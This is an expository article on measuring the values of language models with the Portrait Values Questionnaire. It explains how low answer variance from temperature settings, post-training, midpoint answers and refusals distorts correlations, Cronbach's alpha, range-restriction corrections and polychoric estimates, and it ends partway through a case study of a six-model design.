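# Low correlations between value items when a language model's answers barely vary

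## How value questionnaires are given to language models, and why the answers bunch together

A value questionnaire is a list of short statements that psychologists use to measure what a person finds important in life, such as safety, independence, or the welfare of others. Since at least 2022, researchers have also given these questionnaires to large language models, which are programs that write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. They want to know the model's scores and whether its answers relate to each other the way a person's do. A person who cares a great deal about tradition tends to endorse several differently worded statements about it, and tends to care less about novelty. If a model's answers follow the same pattern, that is some evidence that the model has coherent values, or at least that it answers the way something with coherent values would.

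Researchers use correlations to test whether a model answers related value statements consistently, and this requires answers that vary. Language models often give nearly the same answer each time they are asked a question. A low correlation between answers to two statements about tradition can therefore mean that the model's values are incoherent, or only that its answers barely varied. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how researchers collect the answers.

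### One item, its scale and the circle behind it

Many of these studies use the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed. The current version has 57 value items, that is, statements that each measure how much the respondent holds one particular value. Every item sketches an imaginary person by what matters to that person. One of them describes somebody who finds it important "to take care of people he/she is close to". The respondent compares this person with himself or herself and picks one of six answers:

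| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not like me at all | not like me | a little like me | moderately like me | like me | very much like me |

The item belongs to a value called benevolence-caring. Three items measure each value, and their average is the respondent's score on it.

The scale is deliberately uneven, with two answers on the "not like me" side and four on the "like me" side. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), who tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, explain that people tend to think it socially desirable to call a value important, so the scale needs finer distinctions on the "like me" side. Crowding at the agreeable end was a known problem with human respondents before anyone gave the items to a language model.

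Schwartz's original theory has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides these into nineteen, for example by separating independence of thought from independence of action. The number is partly a matter of convenience, because the theory treats values as a continuum arranged in a circle, like the colour circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so a person can pursue hedonism and stimulation in the same action. Compatibility falls with distance around the circle, and values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, conflict.

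This implies that, over a large group of respondents, scores on two items that measure the same value should rise and fall together. For example, one item for independence of thought, quoted in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025), describes a person who finds it important "to form his/her views independently". People who choose 6 for this item should tend to score high on the other two items for that value. Neighbouring values should also correlate positively, and opposed values negatively. Researchers often draw this pattern, the value structure, as a map that places strongly correlated values close together. In human data, Schwartz and Cieciuch recovered all nineteen values in the predicted order around the circle.

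Before drawing such a map, researchers usually centre the data. They subtract the respondent's average over all items from each score, because some people give high numbers to everything. If a respondent answers 5 to all 57 items, their centred scores are all zero.

Correlations between items measuring the same value are also lower in human data than one might expect. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that rises with the number of items and their average correlation, averages 0.70 across the nineteen values in Schwartz and Cieciuch's figures. For three equally variable items, that implies an average correlation of about 0.44. Alpha for humility is only 0.47, which implies an average correlation of about 0.23. A correlation of 0.25 between a language model's answers to such items would therefore be poor for most values but ordinary for humility.

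The questionnaire needs little adaptation for a language model. For older versions, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) changes only the pronouns, making them gender-neutral. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) asked each model to rate from 1 to 6 how much the person described in each item was like it, and told it not to elaborate. They supplied all 57 items in one prompt, whereas other researchers start a new conversation for each item.

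### What takes the place of the people

In human research, each row of the data table is a person, and researchers compute correlations across the rows. A language model is a single system, so they have to decide what a row represents. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population in which each answer comes from a new member. They found that earlier studies had taken both views. The choice determines where variation in the answers can come from.

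The simplest method is to give the same model the same questionnaire many times and treat each run as a row of data. Whatever values the model has are the same in every row, so the rows differ only because token sampling is random. When each item is asked in a fresh conversation, the answers are sampled independently, so the expected correlation between any two items is zero, however coherent the model is. When all the items share a conversation, earlier answers can influence later ones and produce some correlation, but this reflects the model staying consistent with what it has already written.

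Researchers can introduce variation from outside the model by telling it to answer as a particular person and treating each persona as a respondent. Rozen and colleagues tried titles with surnames, demographic sketches (an age, a gender, an occupation, a hobby), short characters invented by the models, and "value anchors", which ask the model to answer as a person devoted to, say, obeying all rules and laws. Such instructions can make the answers vary a great deal. *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built from personality and value tests, in which the model Qwen-turbo scored 5.00 out of 5 on every extraversion item after reading a paragraph about being extraverted, and 1.00 on every item after reading the opposite paragraph. If a table contained only these two kinds of rows, every pair of extraversion items would correlate perfectly. The correlations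 would then reflect how thoroughly the model follows a description, which is a real property of the model but a different one from having an extraverted or introverted character of its own.

A third group of studies varies the prompt and keeps the character the same. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, shuffled the questions into 250 different orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. Sühr and colleagues fixed the answer to the first question at one of its five options and let the model fill in the other 59, a method they call seeding. The answers in these studies vary because the model is sensitive to wording and context, and there is no particular reason for that variation to match a circular arrangement of human motives.

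Finally, the rows can be different models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 of them in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. In one respect, such a sample comes closest to a sample of people, because the respondents differ before anyone asks them a question. But they may not differ much, since their developers train them in similar ways and towards similar ends. Zhang and colleagues found that the models form a tight cluster at the edge of the range that human survey respondents cover.

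### How the answers come to bunch

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a questionnaire item, this gives a probability for each answer from 1 to 6. The program then either draws an answer at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one. The second method is called greedy decoding, and is described in the review *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Lowering the temperature setting brings random drawing closer to greedy decoding. If an option has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most likely option approaches 1.

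Suppose a model gives a probability of 60% to answer 5, 25% to answer 4 and 15% to answer 6. At temperature 1, repeated runs produce a standard deviation of 0.62 scale points, which is enough variation to work with. At temperature 0.2, the probabilities become 98.7%, 1.2% and 0.1%, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.11, while at temperature 0 it is zero.

Temperature zero can also hide differences between respondents. If one persona gives answer 5 a probability of 51% and another gives it 95%, both answer 5 at temperature zero, and the table shows two identical rows. *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), cites a related warning from Miller that a lower temperature may only move variance from one place to another. In Miller's true/false example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Going from temperature 1 to temperature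 0 rounds each one to the nearer end, which raises the variance of the estimate from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated runs of an item become identical while the items move further apart, which is unhelpful for a correlation over runs because it depends on variation between runs.

Researchers still have sensible reasons for choosing low temperatures. In *AIPsychoBench*, a 2025 collection of 21 psychological scales, Xie, Ma and colleagues set the temperature to zero to measure each model's stable characteristics without random noise. This is defensible for estimating an average score, but Rozen and colleagues note that it makes analyses that depend on variance difficult. A temperature that suits averages can ruin those analyses, and a study that reports both from one data set will usually have favoured one of them.

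However, raising the temperature does not always make the answers vary enough. When Sühr and colleagues gave their models a personality test without personas or seeding, the answers varied too little for factor analysis (a method for finding groups of items whose answers vary together), even at higher temperatures. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, it will still give that answer almost every time after a moderate increase in temperature.

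Some of this confidence plausibly comes from post-training. A model first learns to predict text from the internet and books. In post-training, developers then use human-written examples and human judgements of its output to make it follow instructions and behave acceptably. A model that has learned to be helpful, considerate and calm will describe itself that way on a questionnaire. In tests by Li and colleagues, Llama3-70b averaged 4.89 out of 5 on agreeableness, with a standard deviation of 0.31 across the items, while people in the United States averaged 3.78. With nine agreeableness items, the model's figures mean eight scores of 5 and one of 4. This is a ceiling effect, because the scale would have no room to show it if the model were even more agreeable.

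The model is from 2024, but larger models still show the tendency. Among the open models that Tosato and colleagues tested, larger ones scored higher on desirable traits such as conscientiousness, lower on undesirable ones such as narcissism, and varied less on each question. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave survey vignettes to people and to models before and after post-training, and drew 200 answers per vignette. The post-trained models varied less than the people did. Base models, which have been through only the first phase of training, gave far more invalid answers and more erratic ones. So post-training may well remove variation, but some of the variation it removes is not useful.

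Agreeing with whatever an item says is different from wanting to look good. Psychologists detect it with reversed items, such as "I am introverted" in a test of extraversion. After the scores on the reversed items are flipped (a 5 becomes a 1, a 4 becomes a 2), a consistent respondent should score about the same on both kinds. Sühr and colleagues define agree bias as the average score on the ordinary items minus the average flipped score on the reversed ones. It is 4 for a program that always answers 5, and it averages close to zero across about a million human test-takers. In 2023 they measured 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A model reaches 1.5 if it answers 3.75, on average, both to the statements and to their opposites. GPT-4's agree bias was higher than that of 89% of the humans but not statistically significant.

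Those models are now several generations old, and later results differ. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, took legal questions with two possible answers and rephrased them as yes/no questions. In English, this increased the number of answers on the "no" side by between 31% and 203% across all five models. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" regardless of what it commits them to, but the answers to "Do you disagree that…?" fit that conclusion poorly. Answering "no" to that question meant accepting the statement, and all five models did so less often than they had accepted it under the neutral wording. Across the English wordings, the models consistently shifted towards rejecting the statement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Classifying contract clauses is also very different from rating one's own values, so the result doesn't refute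 the earlier one, but it does show that language models don't lean towards agreement in every setting. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compares models with human survey respondents, using survey data from October 2026. The models' errors fit a failure to handle reversed and negated wording better than they fit a general inclination to agree.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire has no reversed items to check whether a model agrees with everything. Every portrait describes something the person values. A model that rates every portrait as like itself will score high on both stimulation and security, and the only sign of the problem is that these opposed values come out equally important.

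Other models' answers cluster at the middle of the scale. The most extreme case is in the 2024 benchmark of Li and colleagues, where ChatGPT, Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b all scored 3.00 on extraversion with a standard deviation of 0.00. The standard deviation is taken across the items of the trait, not across repeated runs, so these models answered every extraversion item with 3, "neither agree nor disagree". Li and colleagues used the standard deviation to measure internal consistency, and they credited Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b with human-level stability. But a model that gives the neutral answer to every item is perfectly stable by that measure. Assigning the model a personality did not necessarily make its answers more varied. When GPT-4 was told only that it was extraverted, its extraversion score fell from 3.50 to 3.00 and its standard deviation from 0.87 to zero. A full paragraph of description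 raised the score to 5.00, the top of the scale, but the standard deviation was still zero.

Current models still answer this cautiously. In *Probable but Not Valid*, people chose one of the two ends of the scale in 27% of their answers and gpt-5.4-mini did so in 2.4%, while every model used the midpoint at least as often as people did. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with European survey respondents, provides less direct evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and a Mistral model both agreed less with a respondent as the respondent's own answers became more extreme, as one would expect of models that favour middle answers.

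The available answers affect how visible this caution is. The Portrait Values Questionnaire has six options and no neutral one, so a model with no clear preference must still lean one way. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models stated their preferences between pairs of options, but could also answer that both were equal or that it depends. They chose one of these two answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice would have made all of those answers look like firm preferences.

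Language models do not always give a usable answer. With the plain wording of human questionnaires, Xie and colleagues obtained valid answers to an average of 70.12% of their questions across six models. The rate was 87.26% for Gemini 2.0, 56.52% for GPT-4 and 49.94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the other replies were statements that an AI has no personal feelings or that both sides have merit. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and their refusal rates differ too much for the average to be applied to newer models. A refusal leaves a missing value, and how the analyst handles it (leaving it blank, entering a midpoint or asking again) can change a correlation.

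### How constant the answers turn out to be

Several results suggest that a language model's answers are not constant. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), 25 models answered each item 30 times at temperature 1.0, and no item had zero variance within any model. This is probably the best evidence that near-deterministic answers are avoidable under ordinary sampling, but nonzero variance is a modest threshold. An item with twenty-nine answers of 5 and one answer of 4 meets it, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

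Even at a low temperature, a model's answers can vary when no option is clearly more probable than the rest. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 an emoji-prediction task five times at temperature 0.2, and more than half of the questions got inconsistent answers. The same models were highly consistent on mathematics questions. Choosing an emoji for a message is subjective, like answering a value item, but it offers many more options than a six-point scale, and most of them are close competitors. One has to check the data to see whether a given value item also lacks a clearly most probable answer.

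In practice, a model can give different outputs to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Didenko and colleagues cite a warning about this in Anthropic's documentation. They also cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open model and got 80 different texts. The texts differed because servers group requests into batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic. With software that removes this dependence, all 1,000 texts were the same. A tiny numerical difference can tip a choice between two tokens, and a one-digit answer involves only one such choice, while a long text involves many. For questionnaires, the effect should therefore be much smaller and confined to items on which two answers are nearly tied, and it would be noise unrelated to any value.

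Tosato and colleagues collected more than two million answers, the largest body of evidence for instability. At temperature zero, changing only the order of the questions produced standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales, even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. In a comparison at temperature 0.6, letting a model reason step by step before answering mostly made its answers vary more. The researchers conclude that current models lack the consistency that safety-critical uses require.

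Answers with a standard deviation of 0.3 across orderings still bunch together. An item that gets a 4 under nine orderings out of ten and a 5 under the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. The tenth ordering is a reason for concern if the model needs to behave the same way tomorrow, but anyone correlating the item with another still has the same answer to it in nine of every ten rows. Answers are often both too unstable to show consistent behavior and too uniform to be useful for correlations.

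The standard deviations in these studies measure different kinds of variation, so they are not interchangeable. Li and colleagues computed theirs across the items of a trait, Tosato and colleagues across question orders, and the study of 25 models across repeated runs. A correlation between value items depends on how much each item varies across the rows used to compute it, whether those are runs, personas, wordings or models. A model can answer 3 to everything in one setup and range from 1 to 5 in another, as GPT-4 did on extraversion when Li and colleagues changed the paragraph before the questions.

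## How little variation changes a correlation

Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For two value items, each respondent has two differences, one between their score and the average on each item. Multiplying each respondent's two differences and averaging the products gives the covariance. Dividing the covariance by the product of the items' standard deviations gives *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1.

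If every respondent gives an item the same answer, every answer equals the item's mean. The item's standard deviation and its covariance with any other item are then both zero, so *r* is 0/0, which is undefined. Statistics programs usually return a missing value. A researcher who replaces it with a zero is claiming that the items are unrelated, but the data can't show whether they are.

### Signal and noise

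Usually the answers vary a little. Suppose two items measure the same value equally well, and each answer is the sum of a part that both items share and a part peculiar to that item or run. Call the variance of the shared part S (the signal) and the variance of the other part N (the noise). If the noise on one item is unrelated to the noise on the other, the covariance between the items is S, each item has variance S + N, and

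*r* = S / (S + N).

The table starts from a correlation of 0.75 and narrows the answers in three ways. The last column gives Cronbach's alpha for three such items.

| | Signal variance | Noise variance | Standard deviation of an item | *r* | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Only the signal shrinks | 0.047 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Both shrink in proportion | 0.047 | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
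| The noise shrinks more | 0.1875 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The narrowest answers, with a standard deviation of 0.25, correlate exactly as well as the original ones. The answers with the lowest correlation have more than twice that standard deviation. So a narrow range lowers *r* only when the signal shrinks more than the noise, and you can't tell from an item's standard deviation which shrank.

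For a language model, the effect of low variation on a correlation depends on what the rows of the data table are. If the rows are repeated runs in fresh conversations, they differ only by noise. If the rows are personas, the signal comes from differences between the personas, and much of the noise may come from random token sampling. Lowering the temperature removes sampling noise. As long as the personas still differ in their most probable answers, this can raise the correlation even though the answers vary less. But if post-training pulls all the personas towards the same agreeable answer, the signal shrinks, and the correlation falls unless the noise shrinks with it.

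The formula also counts anything the items share as signal, even if it is unrelated to the value. A persona that agrees with everything a little more than the others will raise every correlation in the table. This is one way that answers can vary little and still have inflated correlations, which also happens with simulated employees.

Psychologists have had the same problem with laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that itself names a colour, and they slow down when the two conflict. Experimenters call this effect reliable because it replicates almost every time. Researchers who study differences between people call a measure reliable if it ranks the same people in the same order on two occasions. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) point out that these two meanings can conflict. An experimenter wants everyone to show nearly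 the same effect, but if people differ less and measurement error stays constant, the ranking becomes less dependable. Similarly, if a language model gives the same answer in every run, the result replicates perfectly, but there are no differences by which to rank the runs.

A better measurement procedure can sometimes help. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned Stroop-type tasks that gave reliable estimates of individual differences in fewer than 100 trials each. A simple option with a language model is to ask each persona the same item *k* times and average the answers, which divides the sampling noise by *k* and leaves the signal unchanged. In the second row of the table, sixteen runs per persona would reduce the noise from 0.25 to 0.016 and bring *r* back to 0.75 if all the noise came from sampling. Noise from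 an item's wording doesn't average out, because it is the same in every run. The expected score, which is calculated directly from the model's answer probabilities, is the limit of this average as *k* grows.

### Cronbach's alpha when answers are constant

Cronbach's alpha compares the variances of the separate items with the variance of each respondent's total. For *p* items,

α = *p*/(*p* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals).

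Answers can be constant across items or across respondents, and the two have very different effects on Cronbach's alpha. Fokoué and Gündüz (2015), in *An Information-Theoretic Alternative to the Cronbach's Alpha Coefficient of Item Reliability*, prove that alpha is 1 if each respondent gives the same answer to all the items. Their proof divides by the variance between respondents, so it requires that respondents differ from each other. Suppose 99 personas answer 3 to everything and one persona answers 4 to everything. Alpha is then exactly 1, but only because one persona differs from the rest. If that persona also answers 3, or is removed from the data, both the variance between respondents and the variance within them are zero, and alpha is undefined.

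A single constant item can also lower alpha. Three items that each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.75 with each other have an alpha of 0.90. If every respondent gives the same answer to one of them, alpha falls to 0.64, although the other two alone would have an alpha of 0.86. It is therefore worth checking for a constant item before concluding that a value with a low alpha is incoherent.

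### A ceiling effect in people

*Breaking the Ceiling* (2026) describes a survey in which Gish and colleagues expected people who feared insects more to use more insecticide at home. Between 47% and 50% of respondents chose the highest of seven scores for their fear of common household species, and the researchers found no meaningful correlation between fear and insecticide use. They suspected that the scale's upper limit had hidden a real relationship, because people with strong fear and people with extreme fear had given the same answer.

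That is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it. Fear of insects may have little to do with how much insecticide people use, and the scores would show the same ceiling either way. *Breaking the Ceiling* also tries another way of measuring aversion to cockroaches. 510 American adults described how they would react to various situations, and language models scored the descriptions. On an ordinary seven-point question, 23% of these people chose the top score. The scores for the descriptions were spread much more evenly, with few people at the top. A wider spread alone doesn't show that a correlation would return, because *r* will stay low if the extra variance is mostly scoring noise.

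### The formula for restricted range

Personnel psychologists have worked on a related problem for more than a century. They want to know how well a test predicts performance among all applicants, but they can only observe the performance of those who were selected.

Suppose a test correlates at 0.60 with performance among all applicants. The test then accounts for 0.36 of the variance in performance (0.60 squared), and other things account for the remaining 0.64. Now suppose an employer takes only applicants within a narrow band of test scores, so that the standard deviation of the scores falls to 0.30 of what it was. The variance due to the test falls to 0.36 × 0.30², or 0.0324, while the 0.64 stays as it was. The test now accounts for 0.0324 out of 0.6724. The square root of that fraction is 0.22, which is the new correlation. In general,

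*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

where *u* is the ratio of the restricted standard deviation to the unrestricted one. The same formula run backwards, with 1/*u* in place of *u*, estimates the unrestricted correlation from the restricted one. Psychologists know this as Thorndike's Case 2 correction.

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps admitted 1,036 soldiers to pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) recounts Robert Thorndike's findings about this group. Across the whole group, every test correlated significantly with success in training. Among those who would have met the standard in force at the end of the war, some of these correlations were no longer significant, and one was negative. The change of sign matters because researchers infer value structure partly from the signs of correlations. The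 Case 2 formula can't correct a wrong sign because it changes only the size of a correlation.

According to Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, the correction requires that the relationship be a straight line, that the scatter around that line be the same everywhere, and that selection depend on the test score alone. Carretta and Ree add that the scores need not follow a normal distribution. They cite a study of 147,288 Navy enlistment records in which every corrected correlation was closer to the true value than the uncorrected one, though the corrections were less accurate when selection was extreme.

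Johnson, Deary and Bouchard (2017), in *Have standard formulas correcting correlations for range restriction been adequately tested?*, got less reassuring results with test scores from a representative sample of 1,208 Scots born in 1936. They knew which of these people took part in a follow-up study at age 77, so they could correct the correlations in that smaller group and compare them with the true ones in the full sample. For two highly correlated cognitive tests, the corrected values were far from the true correlation. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to small departures from a normal distribution, of a size that researchers would usually ignore. They got similar results when they simulated selection in data from 42 other tests. These findings are compatible with the Navy study, since a corrected correlation can be closer to the true value than the raw one and still be far from it.

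### Why the correction suits language models badly

The unrestricted group is hard to define for a language model. Carretta and Ree recommend using the group one wants to draw conclusions about, such as all the applicants to a particular law school. A persona study has no pool of rejected personas with more varied answers. A researcher could use the standard deviation of human respondents, but that would treat the model's answers as if they came from people selected from a larger group, when temperature and post-training change the answers themselves.

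The correction assumes that the scatter stays the same, which is also unlikely. On a six-point scale, a persona that averages 5.5 on an item by answering 5 and 6 equally often has a variance of 0.25. A persona that averages 5.9 by answering 6 nine times out of ten and 5 otherwise has a variance of 0.09. The scatter shrinks near the top of the scale because answers have less room to vary.

Even in human data, selection seldom acts directly on the score of interest (Le and Schmidt, 2006, *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*). Le and Schmidt warn that the direct formula gives estimates that are too low when the restriction is indirect. In the second row of the table above, the underlying value varies less, the noise is unchanged, and the correlation drops from 0.75 to 0.16. Correcting 0.16 with the direct formula, using the observed fall in standard deviation from 1.00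 to 0.54, gives only 0.28 instead of 0.75.

Another formula seems to do much better. Bryant and Gokhale published it in 1972 for restriction that affects both variables indirectly, and Sackett and Yang brought it back into the discussion in 2000. As Carretta and Ree give it, the corrected correlation is

*R* = *r u*₁*u*₂ + √((1 − *u*₁²)(1 − *u*₂²)),

with one ratio *u* for each variable. For the second row it returns exactly 0.75. But it gets there by treating all the variance that disappeared as variance the two items had shared. That is true of the second row and false of the third, where the correlation was 0.75 all along and the formula "corrects" it to 0.98. If two items have a tenth of the human standard deviation and don't correlate at all, the formula gives 0.99. Applied to near-deterministic answers, it will find almost perfect coherence in anything.

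Researchers disagree about how much this matters for human data. According to *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that *u* tends to be 0.90 or higher in studies of current employees. At that level, a correlation of 0.60 falls only to 0.56, so correcting it hardly changes the result. A model whose answers have a third of the human spread has a *u* of about 0.33, far below the values in this dispute.

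### How skewed answers limit a correlation

A correlation can also be low because the two items have different distributions. Suppose a model agrees with one statement in 95% of rows and with another in 50%. The correlation is highest when the model agrees with the first statement in every row where it agrees with the second. Even then, it agrees with the first and rejects the second in 45% of rows, and *r* is only 0.23.

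Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, give the general limit. If the agreement rates are *p* and *q*, the highest possible correlation is

(min(*p*, *q*) − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

One example is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93. Of 199 vaccinated patients, 2 died, and of 158 unvaccinated patients, 19 died. The correlation between vaccination and survival is 0.23, which looks weak. But most patients in both groups survived, and with these totals the correlation could not have been higher than 0.28. Cole's coefficient, which divides the covariance by its largest possible value, is 0.83.

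When a model agrees with nearly every item, neighbouring values can still have a strong positive correlation, but opposed values can't have a strong negative one. Two items with the same agreement rate can correlate at 1. But if a model agrees with both a stimulation item and a security item in 95% of rows, it rejects each in only 5%. Even if these rejections never coincide, the correlation is only −0.05, and it can't go lower however strongly the two values conflict. The circle of Schwartz values depends on negative correlations between opposite sides, so uniform agreement can remove that half of the pattern while preserving the positive correlations between neighbours.

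The same limits apply to a six-point item if a model uses only two of the answers. Correlations are also limited when the model uses more of the scale, because *r* can only reach 1 if the answers to the two items have distributions of the same shape.

### When a few rows decide the result

Suppose two items each get a 5 in 98 out of 100 runs and a 4 in the other two. Their correlation can then take only three values. *r* is 1 if the 4s occur in the same two runs, 0.49 if they coincide in only one run, and −0.02 if they never coincide.

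If the dips are unrelated, there is about a 96% chance that no run will contain both, so −0.02 is the usual result. Moving one item's dip to a run where the other item also dips would change *r* to 0.49, far outside the ordinary 95% confidence interval of −0.22 to 0.18 for 100 runs. That interval is therefore weak evidence that the items have little to do with each other. It relies on roughly normal data, and these data are far from normal. Collecting more runs helps only slowly, since even in 10,000 runs one would expect only four joint dips by chance.

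Changing the coefficient makes the problem worse in this case. Pohle and colleagues recommend Cole's coefficient because it can reach −1 and 1 whatever the agreement rates are. When no run has a dip in both items, it is −1, because the two dips in each item cannot overlap any less. So the same 100 runs show either no relationship or a perfect negative one, depending on the coefficient. Cole's coefficient removes the cap, but it is still calculated from only two dips in each item.

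### What to do with refusals

Suppose a model answers 5 to an item in 90 runs and refuses in 10. If the researcher drops the refusals, or replaces them with the item's average, the variance is zero and *r* is undefined. If the researcher codes them as 3.5, the midpoint of a six-point scale, the item has a standard deviation of 0.45, and all of that variation comes from the coding.

Coding refusals as the midpoint can also produce correlations. Suppose a second item also has 90 answers of 5 and 10 refusals. The two items correlate at 1 if the model refuses both in the same runs, at about zero if the refusals are independent, and at −0.11 if they never coincide. The correlation may be useful as a measure of whether the model refuses consistently, but it is not evidence about the model's values.

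When the answers do vary, filling gaps with the item's average lowers the variance, because every filled value equals the mean. The effect on *r* depends on where the gaps are. If a share *m* of each item's answers is missing, at random and independently for the two items, the correlation is multiplied by 1 − *m*. With 30% missing, about the average rate that Xie and colleagues found with plain questionnaire wording, a correlation of 0.75 becomes 0.53. If the gaps fall in the same rows for both items, *r* doesn't change.

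Dropping refusals avoids this shrinkage if the refusals are unrelated to the answers. But keeping only complete questionnaires discards most runs even at a low refusal rate. With 57 items and an independent 5% chance of refusal on each, about one run in twenty is complete. Dropping only the affected pairs of answers keeps more data, but then each correlation is computed from a different set of rows.

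The more serious risk is that refusals depend on what the answer would have been. Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the chance of a gap depends only on things the researcher has observed. Johnson and colleagues note that many people misread the term as meaning that gaps have no pattern. If a model refuses more often for personas in some age groups than in others, the data can still be missing at random, because the researcher knows each persona's age. But suppose a model answers for most personas and refuses only when the persona would reject an item about equality. Dropping those rows removes the low end of the scale, so the refusals themselves restrict the range of the remaining answers.

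### What polychoric correlations can repair

Some researchers prefer polychoric correlations for questionnaire data because the answers are ordered categories rather than true measurements. *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* (Welz, Mair and Alfons, 2024) describes a model in which each item has a continuous leaning behind it, and thresholds divide that leaning into the available answers. A respondent whose leaning is above the highest threshold answers 6. The method assumes that the leanings behind two items jointly follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, and it estimates the thresholds and the correlation between the leanings that make the observed answers most probable. For yes/no items, this is called a tetrachoric correlation.

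Polychoric correlation partly corrects the distortion caused by coarse answers and unequal agreement rates. In the smallpox data, the tetrachoric correlation is 0.61, compared with an ordinary correlation of 0.23. However, a leaning contains noise as well as signal. If the leanings correlate at only 0.16, as in the second row of the table, even a perfect polychoric estimate is 0.16. The method undoes the effect of rounding answers to whole numbers, but it doesn't correct for respondents differing less than they used to.

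A polychoric correlation, which estimates how the leanings behind the answers to two items are related, is weakest when the answers barely vary. If an item always gets the same answer, the data contain no information about where its thresholds lie or how its leaning relates to anything else. If each item gets only two different answers, researchers can estimate the correlation but can't test the assumption that the leanings are normally distributed. The software paper *smartcor* (2026) illustrates such a test with 500 pairs of answers to two five-point items. A five-by-five table has 24 proportions that can vary freely, and the model fits nine numbers to them (eight thresholds and one correlation), which leaves 15 to check the fit. A two-by-two table has only three free proportions, and the model fits three numbers, so it matches any such table perfectly even if the leanings aren't normal.

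Empty cells are also a problem. In the example of two items with two dips each, if the dips fall in different runs, no run has a 4 on both items and the estimate approaches −1. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the empty cell, as if half a run had dipped on both, which here changes the estimate to about +0.5. *Revisiting Savalei's (2011) Research on Remediating Zero-Frequency Cells in Estimating Polychoric Correlations* (2023) recommends this fix for severely skewed data only when both items have two categories, they are skewed in the same direction, and the researcher expects a strong underlying correlation. The last condition is hard to apply when the researcher is trying to find out how strong the correlation is. Linda Muthén, a developer of the statistics program Mplus, wrote in a 2014 forum reply that if the table for two yes/no items has an empty cell, only one of the items should be used.

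Stock answers can also distort polychoric correlations. Welz and colleagues show that a small share of careless respondents can bias these correlations considerably. They propose an estimator that gives less weight to answers that don't fit the rest, and in one set of personality data its estimates differed from the standard ones by as much as 0.3. This estimator requires the uninformative rows to be a minority, so it may not suit a model that gives its default answer in most rows. A uniform row also isn't necessarily careless. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) points out that people can sincerely give everything the same rating when all the options are popular, as most values are.

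## One value questionnaire answered 300 times by six models

Most early research on the values of language models measured which values a model rates highest. Rozen and colleagues tested whether a model that rates one value highly in a conversation also rates compatible values highly and opposed values low. When the models received only the questionnaire, their value structure looked little like the human one. When the same models had to answer as a person devoted to one particular value, their answers produced a circular structure close to the human one. The questions were the same both times but the source of variation differed, so this is a good case for working out what a low correlation means.

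### The design

The six models, all from 2023 or 2024, were GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion). Each model received each of five prompts 300 times at temperature 0 and 300 times at 0.7, for a total of 18,000 questionnaires and about a million answers.

The plain prompt is the questionnaire without a persona, and the other four each add one of the kinds of persona described earlier. For the names prompt, Rozen and colleagues used 300 combinations of a title and a surname, 60 from each of five ethnic groups. They drew the details of the demographic sketches at random, so a respondent might be a 70-year-old farm worker who enjoys bingo. The models' own character descriptions are two or three sentences long. The value anchor prompt ends with "Answer as a person that is" and a phrase from a different value questionnaire, such as "being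 humble and avoiding public recognition".

These prompts produce very different numbers of distinct respondents. The names prompt produces 300. The list of anchor phrases has only twenty entries (one for each of the nineteen values, plus animal welfare), so 300 runs would repeat each phrase about fifteen times. The plain prompt's runs differ only in that half used portraits of men and half portraits of women.

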